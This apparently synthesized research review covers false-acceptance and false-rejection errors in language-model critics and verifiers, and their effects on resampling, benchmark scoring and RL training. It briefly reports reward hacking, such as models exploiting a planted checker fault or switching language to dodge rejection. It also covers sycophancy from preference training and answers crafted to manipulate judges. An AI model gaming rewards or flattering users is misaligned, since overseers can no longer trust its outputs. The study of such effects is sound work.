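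When correct solutions are rare, even a low false acceptance rate does a lot of harm. In an example from *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), 1% of proposals are correct, and the checker accepts 90% of the correct ones and 1% of the wrong ones, so only 47.6% of the proposals it accepts are correct.

The multiplier also shows whether extra reviews improve the accepted pool. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, used published verdicts from eight language-model judges to compare one call to a random judge with the majority vote of nine calls. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, nine calls raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. The multiplier fell slightly, from 1.84 to 1.79, and final accuracy hardly changed. On GPQA, the acceptance rate fell by a quarter for wrong answers and rose by 7% for right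 ones, and nine calls improved final accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

### The ceiling on resampling

A system that keeps sampling will eventually accept something, but more sampling doesn't make an accepted solution any more likely to be right. If A is the accuracy of accepted solutions and s is the share of attempts that the critic accepts, Iyengar proves that a system with N attempts submits a right solution with probability

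A · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

This assumes that the system picks at random among the accepted attempts and fails if there are none. For the two critics above, the formula gives:

| Attempts | Lenient critic | Strict critic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5% | 18.0% |
| 2 | 32.9% | 31.5% |
| 3 | 33.6% | 41.6% |
| 8 | 33.7% | 64.8% |
| No limit | 33.7% | 72.0% |

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) use this ceiling to argue against the popular hope that a weak model can match a strong one by generating solutions until one passes a check. If the strong model's accuracy on a single attempt exceeds the weak model's accuracy among solutions that pass, the weak model can't match it, however many solutions it generates. They regard false rejections as less of a problem, because the system can keep generating solutions until it accepts a correct one.

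The evidence comes from the Python exercises in HumanEval and MBPP. The original test suites served as the checker, and the much larger suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ determined which programs were correct. Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For many models, the accuracy of passing programs was below GPT-4o's accuracy on one attempt, so no amount of resampling could raise them to that level. Tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect.

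The models are now old, but the argument applies whenever a checker passes some wrong solutions and a generator keeps drawing from the same distribution. A better critic or generator raises the ceiling but doesn't remove it.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if wrong programs do harm. They gave one point for a right program and subtracted up to eight for a wrong one that passed. With a penalty of four, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models tested, even though making more attempts lost no points in itself.

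Their theoretical model explains why programs accepted on later attempts are more likely to be wrong. It uses values from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, where 58% of the tasks are easy (87% of attempts succeed) and 42% are hard (13% succeed). The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values imply that the first attempt produces a correct program that is accepted on 55.9% of tasks and a wrong one that is accepted on 11.0%. A second attempt at the remaining tasks adds 8.5 percentage points to the correct share and 6.1 to the wrong share, and a third adds 2.8 and 3.9. Most easy tasks get an accepted program on the first attempt, so later acceptances come mostly from tasks that the model usually gets wrong.

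The term "false positive rate" is ambiguous here too. Stroebl and colleagues mostly use it for the share of *passing* programs that are wrong, which is higher for weak models, but it can also mean the share of *wrong* programs that pass, which is higher for strong models. Iyengar found that the second share rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o on HumanEval, much as critics catch fewer of a strong generator's errors. Both trends can hold because a weak model writes many more wrong programs. If a model is right 5% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, 22% of its passing programs are wrong. If a model is right 85% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, 5% of its passing programs are wrong.

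A system whose critic gives scores can sometimes exceed the ceiling, because it can submit the highest-scoring attempt instead of any attempt that passes. Accuracy then depends on how reliable the highest scores are. Iyengar tested this with scores from Weaver, which combines many weak critics. On MATH-500, choosing the top-scoring answer was 86–93% accurate, compared with about 81% when judges accepted or rejected each answer. On GPQA, it was only about 43% accurate, worse than a single judge call (46–49%).

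False acceptances do further damage when many problems share a budget of attempts, because each one ends work on an unsolved problem. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, replayed stored attempts by small models on hard problems, with an average of 16 attempts per problem, to compare a policy that took the unsolved problems in turn with one that favoured problems a related model had solved more often. For Pythia-1.4B on MATH problems with a perfect checker, the second policy solved 11.1 percentage points more of the problems than the first. Its advantage was 12.1 points when the checker wrongly rejected 20% of right answers, but it fell to 6.7 points with 2% false acceptance and 0.6 points with 5%.

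At a 5% false acceptance rate, a checker that judges 16 attempts at a problem the model can't solve has a 56% chance of accepting at least one. These false acceptances close unsolved problems, so both policies run out of open problems and it no longer matters which ones they try first. Bae concludes that the false acceptance rate must be well below the share of attempts that succeed, which was between 1% and 9% on these problems.

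### Errors in a measured score

A benchmark that uses a critic as its judge can't resample, so both errors go straight into the score. If a share x of a model's answers is right, the expected score is the one in Collot and colleagues' formula:

m = TPR · x + (1 − TNR) · (1 − x)

False acceptances raise a model's score and false rejections lower it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70%. If a model is right 50% of the time, this judge reports 45% + 15% = 60%. If a model is right 90% of the time, it reports 81% + 3% = 84%. The two errors cancel at a true accuracy of 75%, so the reported score is too high for models below that level and too low for models above it.

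Anyone who knows the two rates can undo the bias. Collecting the terms in x gives m = (TPR + TNR − 1)x + (1 − TNR), and solving for x gives

x = (m + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

A reported 60% becomes (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60, or 50%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test.

In practice the rates are estimates from answers that people have labelled, and dividing by a number below one magnifies the sampling error. With m₀ wrong and m₁ right answers in the labelled set, and a very large test set, the standard error of x is about

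√( (1 − x)² · TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + x² · TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

With 100 right and 100 wrong answers labelled, the corrected estimate of 50% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way at 95% confidence. The TNR matters more when most answers are wrong, and the TPR matters more when most are right. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend labelling a small pilot set before deciding how many more answers of each kind to label.

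The labelled set doesn't need the same share of right answers as the test set, but the critic's false acceptance and false rejection rates must be the same on both. In Li's experiment with coding agents, error rates from an older agent didn't meet this requirement, and using them made the comparison much worse.

### Reward errors in training

Developers use critics in training in two ways. Some keep only the accepted solutions as training examples. The accepted-pool formula then gives the share of wrong examples. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies the formula to a checker that accepts every right solution and shows that this share grows as the generator gets weaker. With a false acceptance rate of 10%, for instance, 9% of the examples are wrong if the generator is right half the time, and 66% are wrong if it is right 5% of the time. Drawing more samples can raise the share further, because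 more solutions to problems with very low pass rates end up in the training set.

In reinforcement learning, the verdict itself is the reward. A common method, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each problem and makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. A right answer earns an average reward of TPR and a wrong one 1 − TNR. The gap between them is TPR + TNR − 1, which is Youden's J. GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, so the effective signal is

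J / √(q(1 − q))

where q is the share of answers that receive a reward. From this, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, predict that a model learns if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative.

They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and flipping the rewards at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt. These are the averages of five runs after 1,410 training steps:

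| False acceptance | False rejection | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

As predicted, the sign of J determined whether the model improved. But the two settings with a J of 0.3 ended at different levels, and false acceptances did more damage than the same rate of false rejections. The gap is only 1.4 points on one small model, so it is modest evidence of a general rule.

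Rad and colleagues say the gap fits their formulas for how quickly errors disappear late in training. Those formulas actually point the other way, since they give the faster decline to training without false rejections, which ended lower. The signal early in training explains the result better. When 87% of answers are wrong, the setting with 70% false acceptance rewards about 74% of all answers, and its signal is 0.3 / 0.44, or 0.7. The setting with 70% false rejection rewards only about 4% of them, and its signal is 0.3 / 0.19, or 1.6. A reward that few answers receive stands out more. (The true difference was probably smaller. The model wrote eight answers per problem, and a group in which none earns a reward teaches it nothing.)

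By the same formula, the two settings would be equal when half the answers are right, and false rejections would do more damage once more than half are right. No run came near 50% accuracy, so this reversal is untested. The theory also predicts that all runs with a positive J eventually reach the same accuracy. If so, false acceptances slow training but don't lower final accuracy. The runs were too short to test this.

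Real test suites often accept wrong programs but still have a clearly positive J. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that wrong answers did not become more common in any of the three model families trained with such a suite.

J can be a poor guide to training when errors follow a pattern that the model can learn. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) used checkers with planted faults and found that neither J nor the overall error rate reliably predicted how training would go. In one experiment, as Gupta and Joshi describe it, the checker rewarded wrong answers that contained the word "python". The model trained with it had an accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. Such a checker may have a J close to 1 at the start, when few wrong answers contain the word, but training then makes those answers common.

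A patterned false rejection is usually less dangerous because a model can avoid it and still be right. One model, for example, began to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English. But false rejections still do some harm. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which correcting a rule-based checker's natural false rejections raised the trained model's score from 51.82 to 54.46. If a checker rejects right answers across a whole subject, the model may stop improving in that subject.

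### When false rejection costs more

The argument for avoiding false acceptance assumes that the system can try again. With one attempt, the system in the example above delivers a correct solution 18% of the time with the strict critic and 30% of the time with no critic. Iyengar found the same effect with a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified. Filtering a single attempt through a language-model critic cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the critic rejected some correct patches and the system had nothing to submit in their place. A planning method that set the cut-off from labelled data used no critic for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more.

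Review has a similar problem, since a person has to deal with every flag. Suppose 10 of every 100 pieces of work are wrong. If a stricter reviewer's TNR and false rejection rate are both 10 percentage points higher, it catches one more error and raises nine more false alarms. The change is worthwhile only if one missed error does more harm than nine false alarms.

A strict critic can still be preferable. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes a method for doing economic theory with language-model agents, treats each of the critic's objections as a lead for a person to assess. Its author warns that this assessment can also go wrong, but considers missed errors the greater danger because a flaw shared by the generator and the critic would pass unnoticed.

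Critics reject a larger share of right answers on hard problems, where right answers are already scarce. Gupta and Joshi cite a critic that rejected 49.0% of the right answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter. Scarcity also makes a rejected right answer harder to replace. If a generator is right once in 100 attempts, it needs about 100 more attempts to produce another right answer.

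Making a critic stricter can then greatly increase the number of attempts needed while doing little for accuracy. Bae set the cut-offs of several reward models (models trained to score answers) so that they accepted only 1% of wrong answers to hard problems, and they then accepted just 2% to 15% of right ones. The best result came from a Qwen model on MATH-500 problems where the generator was right about 13% of the time. Its TPR was 15%, which gives an accuracy of about 69% under the accepted-pool formula, at roughly 50 attempts per right acceptance. On hard GPQA questions, where the generator was right about 12% of the time, the same model's TPR was 2%, which gives an accuracy of only about 21%, at more than 400 attempts per right acceptance. The model could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones on these questions, so a strict cut-off mostly reduced the number it accepted.

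More attempts don't help if the critic rejects every correct solution to a problem. In 2024, Stroebl and colleagues were unsure whether this happened in practice. It does happen with model-written checkers, since many of those in VerifierBench rejected every valid solution to their task.

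## Why most reports find more false acceptance

### A survey of 58 studies

Papers on critics often treat leniency as a general property of language models. The broadest check on that claim is Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 survey of automatic rewards for training. They searched Google Scholar, OpenReview, a preprint server and the reference lists of four starting papers for work up to September 2026. They screened the results by title and abstract, read the rest in full and kept 58 studies. For each study, they recorded the kind of checker and the source and direction of its errors.

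| Checker | Usual error | Example from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that match the final answer to a key | False rejection | 10.4% false rejection and no false acceptance on MATH-500 |
| Test suites written by people | False acceptance | The MBPP tests passed 15.3% of the programs that a larger suite failed |
| Test suites written by models | False rejection | 61.9% of one set were defective and rejected the reference patch |
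| Language-model judges | False acceptance | 33.6% false acceptance and 16.2% false rejection on MATH-500 |

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends on what it checks and who built it. A matching rule rejects correct answers written in an unexpected form. In an example from *TinyV* (2025), the answer key ends in (3, +∞) and the model's answer ends in (3, ∞). A test suite tries a limited number of inputs, so it passes programs that fail on other inputs. Model-written tests tend toward false rejection, as VerifierBench's checkers did.

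The survey also includes a model-based checker, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM, that rejected 39.2% of correct responses but accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones. The wrong responses were artificial corruptions of correct ones, which are probably easier to catch than natural mistakes, so the model may accept natural mistakes more often.

The survey cites only two of its 58 studies to support its statement that generative judges mostly accept. One supplied the MATH-500 rates. The other found that most of the answers its judges disagreed on were wrong, which suggests over-acceptance but doesn't measure it. Studies of judges that score responses against a list of criteria add some support. One weak judge wrongly credited 19.8% of science criteria and wrongly denied 4.4%, when measured against a panel of stronger models. Most of the survey's judges had a reference answer, so the survey contains little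 evidence about critics that work without one. Some of its highest false acceptance rates come from answers written to manipulate the judge, so those rates are a poor guide to how often judges accept ordinary mistakes.

Reference-free critics also vary in which error is larger. False acceptance was the larger error for most models on Hard2Verify, but false rejection was larger in nearly all of Jin and Chen's comparisons on code. False rejection can also be larger in mathematics. In *RIDE* (2025), GPT-5-mini judged solutions to 2,000 mathematics questions without seeing the answers. Of the Qwen2.5-Math-7B solutions it accepted, 98% were correct, but it accepted only 79% of the correct solutions. Together with its overall accuracy of 85.7%, these figures imply a false rejection rate of 21% and a false acceptance rate of about 3%.

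Many critics of mathematics and short answers show more false acceptance than false rejection, but this pattern holds much less well for critics of code. Researchers have offered several explanations for the pattern, and more than one may be right.

### The work of finding an error

A critic can accept a solution by following its argument line by line, but to catch a mistake it usually has to redo the step that the generator got wrong. A critic that skips this work therefore tends to accept the solution.

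*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined what judges had done before they reached a mistaken verdict. One of its tasks was ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. In 89–100% of the false acceptances on ARC, the judge adopted the proposer's rule and reran the proposer's own examples, but never checked the rule against the held-out grid. The models acting as critics also endorsed wrong proposals more often than they invented objections to correct ones, in every pairing of models. (These are counts of errors, so they depend partly on how many proposals were wrong.)

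Omissions are a useful test because a missing step gives the critic no faulty text to object to. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), models looked for planted errors in chains of reasoning, and omissions were the hardest kind to detect. With a generic prompt, the critic caught 31% of omissions and wrongly flagged 20% of the sound chains. A prompt that listed the kinds of error caught 79% without flagging more sound chains, which raised d' from about 0.3 to 1.6. A prompt that asked specifically about omissions caught 90% but flagged half of the sound chains, so d' was about 1.3. Because the same critic could find most omissions when told what kinds of error to expect, its misses with the generic prompt came largely from what it looked for.

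More computation doesn't always reduce false acceptance. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) had multimodal models judge whether agents had completed tasks on websites, computers and robots. Some of the models detected only half of the failures, and neither longer reasoning nor majority voting removed the problem. It worked better to have the critic describe what success should look like, based on the task and an initial screenshot, before it read what the agent had done. This raised failure detection by up to 25 percentage points and accuracy by up to 14.

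Jin and colleagues found something similar with medical images. When they swapped each image for a close match from the same dataset, critics still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted before and 70.4% of the right ones. Some of the new images may have supported the same answer, but the small difference suggests that the critics' acceptances depended little on the details that made an answer right or wrong. They then had the model identify one visible feature that would separate the proposed answer from a rival, and look for that feature without knowing which answer was which. Average false acceptance was 14.6 percentage points lower than with the best method that hid the proposed answer, and balanced accuracy was higher.

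A false rejection can also take little effort, which weakens this explanation. Jin and Chen's critics often alleged a logic error without giving an input that would expose it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* attributes false acceptances to critics doing too little work and false rejections to critics doing the wrong work. A critic that skips the work is lenient only if it accepts by default, and a prompt that asks for bugs and fixes may well change that default.

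### Shared mistakes and uneven pairings

Critics accept their own errors more readily than other models' errors, and Jin and colleagues' crossed experiment is the best evidence for this. But shared mistakes don't obviously explain why false acceptance is the larger error, since a critic that gets a problem wrong will also reject correct solutions to it.

Suppose a critic solves each problem and accepts only solutions that match its own answer. Let a₁ be its accuracy on problems the generator got right and a₀ its accuracy on problems the generator got wrong. Let r be the chance that, when both are wrong, they give the same answer. Then

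false rejection rate = 1 − a₁

false acceptance rate = (1 − a₀) · r

Because r is at most 1, false acceptance can exceed false rejection only if the critic is less accurate on the problems the generator got wrong. With a₁ at 90%, a₀ at 30% and r at 50%, false rejection is 10% and false acceptance is 35%. If r falls to 10%, false acceptance drops to 7%, below false rejection. The explanation therefore works best for questions with few plausible wrong answers, or for misconceptions that many models share. Such misconceptions may be common. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges made such similar errors that they were worth only about two independent votes.

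Shared mistakes can't explain every lenient critic. Pandit and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 marked nearly every step in Hard2Verify as correct, regardless of which model had written it.

The choice of models also affects how much false acceptance a report finds. Zhou and colleagues found in 2025 that a strong generator's errors are harder to catch, and Andrade and colleagues found that over-acceptance grew with the gap in ability between the agent and its critic. Benchmark builders often collect solutions from a few leading models and then test a long list of critics. On Hard2Verify, most of the critics were weaker than GPT-5, which wrote some of the solutions. The number of lenient critics in such a benchmark therefore depends partly on how many weak models were tested.

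*RIDE* used the reverse pairing, a fairly strong critic and a generator with 7 billion parameters, and found much more false rejection than false acceptance. That fits the explanation, although one pairing is weak evidence. Llama-3.1-8B doesn't fit, because it was among the weakest critics on ProcessBench and yet rejected almost every correct solution. A weak critic can't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but something else must determine whether it tends to accept or reject them.

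### Training that rewards agreement

Many papers attribute the greater false acceptance to the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. They then use preference training, which makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of answers preferred by people or by a model standing in for them.

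According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), if raters prefer answers that accept their premises, a reward model trained on their choices learns to reward agreement, and a language model trained against that reward model learns to agree even with false claims. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models for this flaw, using questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer. On questions that a reward model judged correctly without the suggestion, it favoured the user's wrong answer in 11.7% to 86.9% of cases, depending on the model and the question set.

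Agreeing with a user is different from passing a faulty proof, because the person who asks for a review may have no stake in the solution and may want to hear about its faults. Andrade and colleagues suggest pretraining and preference training as possible causes of over-acceptance, but tested neither. Jain and colleagues call the leniency of their code-feedback judges "agreeableness bias", which describes the pattern without establishing a cause.

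In the most direct comparison, Lu and colleagues found that Qwen critics accepted a larger share of their own solutions, both right and wrong, after post-training. They attribute the change mainly to GRPO, which Qwen's developers had used to improve reasoning, so the result provides little evidence about the effects of preference training. They leave open whether the bias towards familiar reasoning starts in pretraining or later.

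Several studies follow models through the stages of training, though on tasks that are related to a critic's but not the same. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five lineages on multiple-choice questions. Every base model already shifted towards an answer that someone in the prompt had endorsed. Mentioning an option without endorsing it produced at least half the shift that a professor's endorsement did. A critic's prompt always contains a proposed answer, so the same effect could make a critic lenient before any preference training.

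The same study found that backing down has a different origin. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", most base models kept their correct answers, while every post-trained version gave them up more often than its base. This change was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 models and increased it in OLMo 2. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes truth-bias, a default tendency to believe statements, from agreement that a model learns because raters reward it. A critic that accepts a stranger's flawed proof seems to show truth-bias more than learned agreement.

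Tests of how models judge truth do not suggest that post-training makes them generally credulous. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, asked base and post-trained models from six families whether political claims were true, with worked examples in the prompt so that the base models could do the task. Post-training made every family better at telling true claims from false ones. The OLMo 2 32B base model was slightly more inclined to believe claims from people with lower-status jobs, but post-training made it slightly more inclined to doubt them. This reversal appeared at supervised fine-tuning and amounted to less than one percentage point.

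Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found that the effect of post-training depends on the question. When six models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training lowered d' by an average of 0.34. But when models judged whether statements containing negations were true or false, post-training corrected the poor answers of several base models. Those base models had answered poorly even though probes could read the truth almost perfectly from the internal states of every model. Where Laubrock could compare training stages on the authorship task, most of the change occurred during supervised fine-tuning, and preference training added little.

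Small amounts of training data can also set the direction of a model's judgments. Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to 20,000 ordinary training conversations. The model got better at judging the authorship of newspaper and textbook passages but tended to rank chat messages the wrong way round. In *Critique to Verify* (2025), a critic trained by reinforcement learning on an unbalanced set of solutions soon labelled nearly everything false, while training on a balanced set was stable. A critic's tendency to accept or reject too often may therefore come from the example judgments in its training data, whatever people's preferences were.

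If models had a general habit of agreeing, they should also answer "yes" too often, but the evidence for this is poor. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models favour "no" in English, whether "no" means agreement or disagreement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found strong biases towards "yes" in some models and towards "no" in others. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, 18 of 21 models answered "yes" less often than the stated rule warranted. The effect of such a bias on a critic depends on how the prompt is worded. A preference for "no" produces false rejections if the prompt asks whether a solution is correct, and false acceptances if it asks whether the solution contains an error.

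Comparisons with base models are also difficult because small base models often can't act as critics at all. The base model in *Critique to Verify* sometimes repeated the instructions or the solution instead of reviewing it. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports that base models with 8 and 12 billion parameters couldn't carry out its rubric-based judgments. Any difference between a base model and its instruction-tuned version then reflects both leniency and the ability to do the task. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, the spreads of evidence for right and wrong answers were more unequal in the instruction-tuned models than in the base model, so values of c from the simple formula may not be comparable between them.

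Preference training is a plausible cause of false acceptance, but there is little direct evidence for it because none of these studies isolates its effect. To do so, an experimenter would need to give the same right and wrong solutions to a fine-tuned model before and after preference training, and report both error rates for each version. This is feasible with OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, which were released with checkpoints from each stage of training.

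### Which solutions count as correct

Part of the pattern comes from the labels used to score critics. Answer-only labels depend only on the final answer, while step labels, as *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) defines them, require every step to be free of error. The two therefore differ on solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty step. Gupta and Joshi argue that the choice depends on the checker's purpose, and that if the reward should reflect valid reasoning, passing such a solution is a false acceptance.

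Solutions can reach the right answer through different kinds of faulty reasoning. In an example from *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), the generator finds x = −5 when the true value is 5, but the question asks for |x|, so the final answer is still correct. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a solution that assumes three values of an unknown function without justification and arrives at the right answer. It reports such cases across models, datasets and sampling methods.

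The choice of labels can reverse the apparent direction of a critic's errors. Suppose a critic judges these 1,000 solutions:

| Solutions | Number | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound steps | 400 | 380 |
| Right answer, a faulty step | 100 | 30 |
| Wrong answer | 500 | 50 |

Under answer-only labels, the critic rejects 90 of 500 correct solutions and accepts 50 of 500 wrong ones. Its false rejection rate is 18% and its false acceptance rate is 10%, so it looks strict. Under step labels, the same verdicts reject 20 of 400 correct solutions and accept 80 of 600 faulty ones. The false rejection rate falls to 5% and the false acceptance rate rises to 13%, so the critic looks lenient.

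This happens whenever a critic accepts right-answer solutions with a faulty step less often than sound solutions but more often than wrong answers. The effect can be large on hard problems, because more than half of the right-answer solutions in one ProcessBench collection contained a faulty step. Step labels and the rule that a critic must also locate the error account for some of the leniency reported on mathematics benchmarks.

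Faulty answer matching can also make answer-only labels exaggerate false acceptance. Suppose a generator is right on 800 of 1,000 problems, and the experimenter labels its answers with a rule that wrongly fails 10.4% of correct ones, the rate that Gupta and Joshi cite for MATH-500. The rule then labels 283 answers wrong, of which 83 are right. A perfect critic would accept those 83 and appear to have a false acceptance rate of 29%. If the generator were right on only 200 problems, the same rule would give the same critic an apparent rate of 2.5%. Faulty matching therefore makes critics look more lenient towards strong generators, even when their judgment hasn't changed.
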